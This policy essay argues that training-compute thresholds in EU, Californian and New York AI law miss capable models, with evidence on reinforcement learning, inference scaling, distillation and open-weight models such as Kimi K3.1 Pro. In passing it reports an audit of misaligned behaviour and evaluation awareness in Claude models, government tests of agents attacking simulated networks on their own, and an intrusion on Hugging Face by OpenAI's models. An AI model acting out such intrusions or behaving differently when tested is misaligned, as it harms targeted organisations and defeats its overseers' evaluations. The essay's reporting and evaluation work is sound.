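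According to Nesov, the disclosure is still consistent with more than 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, would then be below the threshold. On Anthropic's trend line, Opus 4.6 is a frontier model but Opus 4.7 is not, because the earlier Mythos Preview had scored higher. If Nesov is right, models below 10^26 operations advanced Anthropic's frontier only until Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and Fable 5 was also above the threshold. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* lists Fable 5 as setting a record of 162 in June, compared with 126 for GPT-4 in 2023. But these are guesses from someone who had just revised an estimate fourfold, and Anthropic's statement would also be true if Fable 5.2 were below 10^26.

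Other participants were more worried about international agreements. Some proposals would let researchers publish better training methods on the assumption that governments monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN fears that dangerous training may already be possible on unmonitored clusters, or may soon be. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which cannot be determined from the disclosure.

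### What a threshold of 10^26 can miss

A threshold of 10^26 operations has probably already missed some Anthropic models that were at the frontier when they were released, though there is no proof that it has missed the most capable model available on any particular date since Mythos Preview. The probable misses are enough to cast doubt on the assumption that risk lies in the largest training runs. They involve closed models from one of the best-known developers in the world, so the problem would exist even if nobody had ever published a model's weights.

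The effect on Anthropic is probably limited for now. If even one of its models exceeds 10^26 operations, the company is still a frontier developer under California's law, though it has duties only for the models above the threshold. The gap would be larger if Kaplan's prediction came true, because a company that kept every run below 10^26 would not be a frontier developer, however capable its models were.

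IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish also warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and said rules should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

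IT之家 also reports McCandlish as saying that the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 threshold. KQED instead explains that the break-in did not meet California's definition of a reportable incident, which is better supported. The models belonged to OpenAI, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use.

### Why compute still matters

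Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with AI's share of the research and the oversight of AI agents. A small training run may depend on many expensive earlier experiments. If so, the companies at the frontier will still be few and rich, even when their individual runs are small. Existing thresholds do not capture this, because they count the operations behind a particular model but not the research that made it efficient.

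Larger runs still tend to produce stronger models at any given date. With k at 0.168, ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units of capability, if methods stay the same. That is about 70 per cent of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and better methods alone would take nearly 16 months to add as much. Developers with the most compute also benefit from new methods. Nesov guesses that recent improvements have made training about three times as efficient, so that a model like Fable 5 would need roughly 10^26 operations. But Nesov also expects Anthropic's next large run to use about 1.5 × 10^27.

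This reply is strongest when it compares models from the same developer, which uses much the same methods for all of them. Between companies, differences in efficiency can outweigh differences in compute. Ho and colleagues score Grok 4 at 2.51, level with OpenAI's o3 and below GPT-5, even though Grok 4 had the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. If a company's methods are six times as efficient as a rival's, it can use 5 × 10^25 operations to match a model the rival trained with 3 × 10^26. California would then regulate only the rival's model, although the two are equally capable.

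## What a count of training operations leaves out

Equal training compute does not guarantee equal capability, even within one company, where methods change little over a few months. Developers can greatly improve a pretrained model through reinforcement learning, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Users can get better results by letting a model run longer. Compute thresholds count only some of this computation, and they give every operation they count the same weight.

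### Reinforcement learning

Kaplan compares models that finished pretraining at almost the same level but ended up with very different abilities. The measure of that level is pretraining loss, which ignores the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. 机器之心 lists the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
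| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), so the Claude losses cannot be compared with the OpenAI ones. Within each company, losses this close suggest, but do not prove, that the models share a pretrained model or have very similar ones. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3.

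GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, yet it scored 12 points below o3. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), GPT-4.5 used 10 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10^26 operations, above California's threshold of 10^26. If o3 was built on a pretrained model that took about as much compute as GPT-4, it would have passed the threshold only if reinforcement learning had used nearly four times as many operations as pretraining. The total for o3 is not public, but the threshold may well have covered GPT-4.5 while missing the higher-scoring o3.

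The European, Californian and New York rules include reinforcement learning in the total, but the total can still understate the effect of that training. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart on Epoch AI's public index and 1.05 units apart on the scale of Ho and colleagues, so one unit equals about 23 points. At the return on extra compute that Ho and colleagues use, gaining 22 points through more compute alone would take about 300 times as many operations. Even at the highest return they found, it would take nearly 90 times as many. OpenAI can hardly have used 300 times GPT-4's compute, because that is more than ten times the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. The calculation mixes two versions of the index, but they agree fairly well: Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06.

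Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* helps to explain how such a large gain can add so little to the total. On AIME, a mathematics contest, 100 times as much inference compute raised scores from about 20 to 80 per cent. Scores rose half as steeply with reinforcement learning compute, so the same gain would take 10,000 times as much. Developers could make increases of that size because they began with very small amounts. In a hypothetical case, a company starts with reinforcement learning at 0.001 per cent of its pretraining compute. After a 10,000-fold increase, reinforcement learning still uses only a tenth as much compute as pretraining, and the total has risen by about 10 per cent. Another hundredfold increase would take the total to 11 times the pretraining compute. Statutory totals therefore understate the contribution of reinforcement learning most while the technique is new.

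OpenAI may have been in that early phase for some time. Mowshowitz points out that its published losses hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that post-training and reasoning produced nearly all its progress from 2023 to late 2025. But OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact.

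Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, who published these losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, instead emphasizes pretraining and argues that most other methods only harness the intelligence that comes from it. This is compatible with Kaplan's examples, since reinforcement learning may bring out, to very different degrees, abilities that a model already has in some form. A regulator that exempts models below a threshold needs an upper limit on what those models can do, but Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set only a lower limit.

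Some training operations may also create more risk than others. Anthropic audited four models from the same generation for misaligned behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, with lower scores being better. Kaplan thinks stronger pretrained models learn more general lessons from alignment training, while intense reinforcement learning can amplify any mistake in how a task is scored. If so, two models trained with the same total number of operations could carry different risks, depending on how the developer divided those operations between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested.

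None of these comparisons completely isolates reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which accounts for 7.6 of the 10.5 points gained in the Claude series, was Anthropic's first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. o1 and o3 are reasoning models too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores and then a trend two to three times as fast. But developers increased reinforcement learning, inference compute and written-out reasoning within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. Ord thinks most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. If so, much of the gain appears only when someone pays for the extra inference.

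### Inference compute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much difference extra inference makes to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. It raised each agent's token allowance in stages and recorded what the agent could do at each level. The rows below come from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, except the fourth, which comes from a separate AISI study of simulated networks.

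| Tasks | Tokens allowed per task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (TerminalBench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro) | From 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25 per cent |
| Mathematics and academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | From 1 million to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22 per cent |
| Narrow hacking tasks | 10 million or more | About 8 per cent of tasks were solved only at this level |
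| Multi-step attacks on simulated networks | From 10 million to 100 million | Gains of up to 59 per cent, with no plateau |
| Health questions (HealthBench) | Usual allowance | Every model reached a plateau |

Long tasks benefit most, because the compute an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One simulated network would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the best models can complete hacking tasks that would take a person up to roughly 2 hours, with 80 per cent reliability, when allowed 2.5 million tokens, and up to roughly 14 hours when allowed 50 million.

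The extra tokens a model uses on a long task take very little compute next to a training run. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 50 million tokens take about 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^7, or 10^19, operations. Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24, or 600,000 times as many. These estimates leave out some of the work of handling long texts, but not nearly enough to close that gap. If a law added a user's inference to the training total, the total would barely change, even though the extra tokens let the model do much longer tasks. Adding up inference across all users would give a large number, but it would mostly reflect how popular the model is, not whether one user could run a 20-hour attack with it.

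Training thresholds rest on the assumption that a model's capability is mostly settled when training ends. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this assumption weakens as more progress comes from inference. A threshold can count the inference a company uses to produce worked solutions for training its next model, because that is part of making the model, but it cannot count the inference customers use after release. Ansari found in *Beyond Training* (2026) that the EU threshold, the revoked American order and the British code of practice do not address inference.

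In AISI's simulated corporate network, replacing GPT-4o with Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, improved results far more than a tenfold increase in tokens did. Agents given 10 million tokens completed an average of 1.7 steps with GPT-4o and 9.8 with Opus 4.6. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra inference than older ones, so a larger allowance tends to widen the gap between strong and weak models. If the models that gain most also used the most training compute, a training-compute threshold could still cover the right ones. AISI compared models by release date and did not relate the gains to training compute, so its results do not show whether this is the case.

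Extra inference also increases some risks more than others. AISI saw the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. It suggests that gains may be smaller where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. An agent can readily check its work when hacking. Feedback is probably slower when it helps someone make a biological weapon, since much of the work happens in a laboratory and takes days to succeed or fail. Leaving out inference therefore probably matters more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

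Using training compute only as a first filter also presents a problem, because the tests that follow need large token budgets. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI with the security company Irregular, concluded that evaluators need such budgets to understand what recent models can do. As tokens get cheaper, more people will be able to afford budgets that a developer considered unrealistic at release, so a model can become more capable in practice without further training.

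### Distillation

A distilled model, or "student", learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" without repeating the work that produced them. If the teacher found a correct proof after a thousand failed attempts in reinforcement learning, the student can train on the finished proof. The operations spent on the failed attempts count toward the teacher's total but not the student's.

In a hypothetical case, a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, generates a trillion tokens of text. A student model with 30 billion active parameters then trains on 15 trillion tokens, including the trillion from the teacher.

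| What the student's total includes | Operations |
|---|---|
| Its own training | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Its own training and the writing of the teacher's text | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| All of that and the teacher's training | 3.0 × 10^26 |

The first total resembles the count under Californian and New York law, and the second resembles the European count, which includes synthetic data. Both leave out about 99 per cent of the operations that contributed to the student. The third total is also misleading. If a company distilled ten students from the same teacher, the company would count the teacher's training ten times. A very small student that had learned little would also be classed with the world's largest models. Accountants face a similar problem when one process yields several products, and any way of dividing the cost between them is partly arbitrary.

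Under California's rule, the operation count for a fine-tuned copy includes the operations used to train the original. A student model distilled from a teacher has its own parameters, and its count includes none of the teacher's operations, although it may end up closer to the teacher in ability than a badly modified copy would. New York's deleted distillation clause would have covered some student models without assigning them a share of the teacher's operations.

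Some models may already have learned from teacher models whose training operations are not included in their counts. In the discussion that backslashN started about Anthropic's disclosure, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from the pretrained model behind Mythos 5. If that guess and Nesov's compute estimates are right, the count for Opus 4.8 is below 10^26 operations but excludes a larger training run that contributed to its capabilities.

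### How far a fuller count would help

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that legislators could fix much of this by changing which operations count. California and New York could follow the EU in counting the computation used to generate synthetic text, while keeping their threshold at 10^26 operations. This could determine whether a model near the threshold is covered.

Compute still predicts capability in general. Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy, whereas Ansari says the idea that training compute determines capability is false at the frontier. They can both be right. Across all models, from those a student could train to those that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, compute varies by many orders of magnitude and easily outweighs other differences. But regulators have to sort models within a factor of ten of a threshold, and among those, a 22-point difference from post-training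 can make a model trained with less compute the more capable one.

Even a fuller count would treat an operation that adds a great deal of capability the same as one that adds almost none. Legislators could give extra weight to operations in reinforcement learning, but the right weight changes as developers use more reinforcement learning, and outsiders seldom know how much they use. There is also no good rule for how much of a teacher model's training to assign to each student model.

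Even a complete count of training operations leaves out inference after a model's release. According to Ansari, the most detailed defence of cumulative counting under the AI Act covers only training and leaves inference as an open problem. To cover inference, regulators would have to monitor how people use models, which intrudes on privacy far more than checking a training run does. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But that finding depends on cooperation from the company running the model, and none of the 20 is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs a model itself.

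## How close open-weight models come, and on how much compute

People can run open-weight models on their own machines, where regulators can do little to monitor inference. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones on general ability, which leaves governments little time to prepare for a new ability before it becomes freely available. Its training probably took about a fifth of the compute at which Californian law applies, so regulators may not learn about such a model in advance from the size of its training run.

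### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

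6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The two companies used almost the same amount of text. The compute differs because DeepSeek-V3 has about an eleventh as many active parameters as Llama. Training Llama took nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 operations, while training DeepSeek-V3 took a third of it.

On Epoch AI's capability index, DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.0 and Llama 129.0. The error ranges overlap, so it is safer to say that DeepSeek-V3 is at least as capable as Llama than to say it is better. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, five months of progress would only halve the compute needed. Much of the elevenfold difference in compute must therefore have another cause, probably Meta's choice of a dense design.

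In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it made by training DeepSeek-V3 further with reinforcement learning. This took about 6 per cent more compute and raised the score to 139.7. A month later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10^26 operations, about a hundred times as many as R1. GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, so the comparison partly reflects different post-training. Even so, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered GPT-4.5 but not R1, which is free to download and scored about the same.

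Leading open-weight models continued to use relatively little training compute throughout 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for that year's main releases from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai mostly lie between 3 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, as does its estimate for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Kimi Team (2025) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

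Later training runs were larger. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April, took 9.7 × 10^24. The second figure is only 3 per cent below the European threshold, well within the 30 per cent error that the Commission accepts in estimates. Only DeepSeek's own records could show which side of the threshold the model is on.

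### The leading open-weight models of autumn 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. It released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that anyone can now deploy the model independently. Moonshot AI's model card for K3, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active.

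Moonshot has not published the number of tokens it trained Kimi K3 on, the chips it used or how long they ran, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese article on the model's training, so K3's compute has to be estimated. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would pass 10^25 operations at 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 at 160 trillion. Moonshot had already used 15.5 trillion tokens for the much smaller K2. Epoch AI's compute figures imply about 30 trillion tokens for K2.5, if it has as many active parameters as K2, and about 33 trillion for DeepSeek V4-Pro, given the 49 billion active parameters listed in Intelligibberish's blog post *Open Source AI Wins* (2026).

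The table below assumes that every model was trained on 30 trillion tokens. Most of the parameter counts come from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis' list *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, which does not include training tokens. The active parameter counts are published figures, except the one for Amazon's Ergo, which comes from the model's label in a public catalogue. All the compute figures are estimates and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

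| Model and developer | Released | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 | Compute at 30 trillion tokens | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | October 2026, weights 4 November | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | Probably above 10^25, below 10^26 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T (Alibaba) | Previewed July 2026 | 95 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10^25 | Probably above 10^25, below 10^26 |
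| Ergo (Amazon) | Weights 1 December 2026 | 55 billion | 30 trillion | 9.9 × 10^24 | Too close to 10^25 to tell |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | By late 2026 | 52 billion | 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | Too close to 10^25 to tell |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | By November 2026 | 50 billion | 33 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 | Too close to 10^25 to tell |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | By August 2026 | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | Probably below 10^25 |
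| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 17 October 2026 | 16 billion | 104 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | By November 2026 | 6 billion | 278 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |

The conclusion about 10^26 is much firmer than the individual estimates, because Moonshot would have needed about five times as much text as the table assumes to reach that threshold, and every other developer would have needed even more.

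Moonshot's hardware also makes it unlikely that K3's training run reached 10^26 operations. Wallstreetcn guesses that the company has several thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. On 5,000 H100s at half their peak speed, a run of 1.9 × 10^25 operations would take about three months. A run of 10^26 would take about 15 months, but K3 came out only a year after K2. Using 8-bit numbers could roughly halve both times, so the larger run is still possible.

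Post-training adds an unknown amount of compute. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro reuses K3's pretraining and that Moonshot greatly increased the compute for reinforcement learning, which it ran jointly across hundreds of fields. The score rose from about 44 to about 55 on one of Artificial Analysis's indices. The total would pass 10^26 only if post-training used more than four times as many operations as the estimated pretraining. European law would also count the compute used to generate synthetic training text, so the models closest to 10^25 may be above it.

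Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the company could not simply scale up compute and so had to focus on research and efficiency. Moonshot's announcement, *Kimi K3*, reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. If K3 also took about six times as much compute, its training was equivalent to using roughly 15 times K2's compute. An Interconnects essay of the same title ranked Moonshot third in peak performance, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the essay, Chinese laboratories have far less compute than American ones but can spend a larger share of it on training because their customers use less.

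Among the models in the table, those with more compute do not consistently score higher. On 20 November, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 341 points on its Progress Index and Hy4 327. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had 320 and its Qwen3.8 2.4T had 318, although the second model has 16 times as many active parameters. Part of the smaller model's score may come from distillation from a larger one. Either way, people who download the smaller model can run it on modest hardware, and it matches Qwen3.8 2.4T on this index.

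Nine companies on the list, all Chinese, had an open-weight model that scored at least 318. Amazon, Mistral in France and the American start-up Thinking Machines also publish large open-weight models. A regulator could still list these dozen companies by name, but it could not have found them with a threshold of 10^26, and only two of the eight models in the table are clearly above 10^25.

Entry costs are low compared with the budgets of the largest laboratories. Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. At that price, the final training run would have cost about $2 million for K2 and about $13 million for K3. Salaries, failed runs and experiments are extra and may cost far more.

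### Measuring the lag

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is usually measured in days. For a given date, it is the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as the best open-weight model available on that date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to the Progress Index, which combines many tests using the same kind of statistical model that Ho and colleagues used.

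On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, counting from when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so it is shorter when measured at release. It was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

If Vladimir Nesov's guess that the Fable models took more than 10^26 operations to train is right, Moonshot matched one of them within about two months of its release, with perhaps a fifth of the compute or less. Both compute figures are uncertain because neither company has published its total.

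Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla, which makes open-source software and argues for open AI, collects several in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). One uses METR data on the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could, a difference of 0.8 of a doubling. Closed models took 5.5 months to double their task length, so the lag is 0.8 × 5.5, or 4.4 months.

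*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) repeated the day-counting method on 18 benchmarks and averaged the results.

| Measure of general ability | Date | Lag | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, best open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Progress Index, best American open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
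| Epoch AI's capability index, average gap | September 2026 | About 4 months | Mozilla |
| Length of task, METR data | September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Average of 18 benchmarks | June 2026 | Just under 5 months | Dborin |

Lags measured in days look more precise than they are, because the best closed score rises in steps. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind closed models, a gap that reaches back to the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. On Epoch AI's index, Llama scored 0.2 points higher than that first version of GPT-4o. That difference is far smaller than the margin of error, but it makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June, the first closed model to match Llama, which cuts the lag to 33 days.

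The choice of index matters even more for DeepSeek-R1. Raschka finds a lag of 130 days, but the lag based on Epoch AI's scores is between five and seven weeks, because on that index R1 clearly beat the preview version of OpenAI's o1 and trailed only the full version. A reasonable estimate is that leading open-weight models are roughly two to six months behind on general tests, but the indexes differ too much to reliably show a change of three weeks.

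### Whether the lag is shrinking

In June 2026 Dborin fitted a straight line to open-weight models' lags on Artificial Analysis's main index since the summer of 2024. The line reached zero on 3 December, but he did not believe the forecast, because the average lag across the 18 benchmarks had barely changed over that period. Much of the improvement on the main index came from coding. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was three months behind by Raschka's measurement on the newer Progress Index.

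The lags Raschka measures at release show no steady trend either. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two consecutive improvements from one company are weak evidence of a lasting change, especially since Ergo, released less than a month after K3.1 Pro's weights, was 175 days behind.

The best evidence for a shrinking lag comes from METR's data. According to Mozilla's fit, the length of task that open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates had continued, open models would have caught up in about 11 months. But the fit dates from September at the latest, before Anthropic and OpenAI released their strongest models of the autumn, and a small difference between two growth rates is hard to establish from a few dozen models.

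Comparisons over long periods can also mislead because each benchmark suits the models of a particular period, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The leading models have little room left to improve on an old test, so followers seem to catch up even if they are as far behind as ever on newer, harder work. The researchers nevertheless consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 good enough for much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow, which they would not have said of R1.

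If closed models are improving faster than before, a constant three-month lag means a growing difference in ability. On the Progress Index, the best closed score rose by about 14 points between June and the start of September 2026, and by about 31 points in the following three months. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind the best closed model.

### Hacking

Premise 3 concerns dangerous abilities, which general tests measure only indirectly. Some tests measure hacking ability directly, and open-weight models do worse on them.

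On Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported the result on 23 October, a day before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models' general lag at that time was roughly half as long.

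The UK's AI Security Institute published its first analysis of the same question in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty to measure particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also used cyber ranges, simulated networks with built-in weaknesses, to test whether the models could plan and carry out a long attack without help. Clark (2026), summarising the result in *Import AI 465*, writes that the gap had shrunk during the year.

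AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was released on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. Evaluators therefore had 11 days to use the model before the public could download it.

One part of the evaluation, ExploitBench, asks a model to turn software flaws into working attacks. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. The leading American models achieved this in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in none, The Decoder reports. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives overall scores of 32.2 per cent for K3 and 76.2 per cent for the top American models. On general tests, K3 was only about three months behind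 its rivals.

K3 did better on a complete attack. The Last Ones, a range that simulates a corporate network, requires a model to work through 32 steps across four parts of the network. TechInformed reports that K3 finished in one of ten attempts, after the evaluators had given it initial access. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The range is easier to attack than a well-run network because it has no defenders who respond, but many small organisations have nobody monitoring their networks either.

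The two results are consistent if most of the steps in the range require persistence and known techniques, while ExploitBench requires new attacks. In that case, K3 could help someone break into neglected systems but would be of little use against well-maintained ones. Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used some when it fought off the intrusion by OpenAI's models in July.

CAISI has tracked American and Chinese models since early 2025 on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. According to The Decoder, both have improved and the Chinese models still trail. The improvement has been uneven. After testing Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model up to then but only a modest advance on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics.

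*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. This may make future results harder to interpret. A low score on ExploitBench would describe the model as released, but a capable attacker might restore part of that ability with further training. Evaluators could try this themselves to find out how much training it takes, which would be more useful to know than the score.

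### Biology

None of these estimates of the lag covers help with biological weapons. The joint evaluation of K3 covered only hacking. CAISI's evaluation of K2 Thinking included scientific knowledge, but answering science questions well is different from guiding a beginner through laboratory work.

The general lag is a poor guide to the lag in biology, as hacking shows. The lag in biology may be shorter because much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers, which every developer can train on. It may be longer because practical advice on failed experiments is scarce in public text, and a company with more money can pay specialists to write it. A developer can also leave sensitive material out of the training data. Biological harm is among the most serious kinds of harm that the thresholds are meant to address, and the evidence on the timing of open-weight models is weakest for it.

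### Learning from closed models, and models that nobody outside can use

Some general scores probably make the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than it is. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scores Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed systems "with fallbacks", and Moonshot's model card compares K3 with Fable 5 on the same terms. A fallback is a second model that answers in place of the first, typically when a safety filter blocks a request. If a weaker fallback answers some of the test questions, the score understates what the main model can do. The effect is probably largest in fields such as security, where filters block the most requests.

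Open-weight developers may also depend on the closed models they are trying to match. According to Miraflow, a company blog, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax in February 2026 of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to hold millions of conversations with Claude and training their own models on the results. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its accusation does not establish how much the conversations contributed to their models.

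The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 does so much worse at exploits than at general tasks. This is plausible because a student model learns from its teacher's answers, and closed developers block many requests for working attacks. If the explanation is correct, open-weight models will continue to lag behind closed ones in the most dangerous fields, and better defences against distillation would lengthen the lag. Distillation cannot explain all of open-weight models' progress, because Moonshot also made its pretraining more efficient, and copying a teacher's answers does not do that.

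Developers can in turn use open-weight models to train other models. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to write some of the early post-training data for its own model, Inkling. A developer that uses a downloaded model this way doesn't need an account that a provider could close. So once one open-weight model has an ability, restricting access to closed models does much less to stop other developers from reproducing it.

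All the lags above are measured from the day a closed model went on public sale, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. By November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored nearly seven points above Fable 5.2 on its internal index. The company's released models had gained about 39 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or a little under two a month. At that average pace, a gain of seven points takes three to four months, or less if progress has sped up. The general lag may therefore be nearer six months than three when measured from the strongest model in existence.

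Moonshot has unreleased work too. Huxiu reports that Moonshot plans a larger flagship, so the gap between the companies' best internal models may be smaller than this suggests. The longer figure applies to dangers that arise inside a laboratory, such as a model escaping its developer's control. For misuse by the public, the relevant figure is the time between the first release of an ability and the day anyone can download a model that has it, though a government with access to unreleased models could start preparing earlier.

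## Whether capable open models defeat the argument or only date its numbers

Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed models on general tests, and training it probably took about a fifth of the 10^26 operations at which Californian law applies. To critics of compute thresholds, models like this refute the idea that risk lies in the largest training runs. Supporters reply that legislators only need to change the number. The two sides often talk past each other, because "the danger is at the frontier" can mean any of three things:

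- New dangers appear first at the frontier.
- Most of the danger at any given moment is at the frontier.
- Regulating the frontier is enough.

### What an open model below the threshold contradicts

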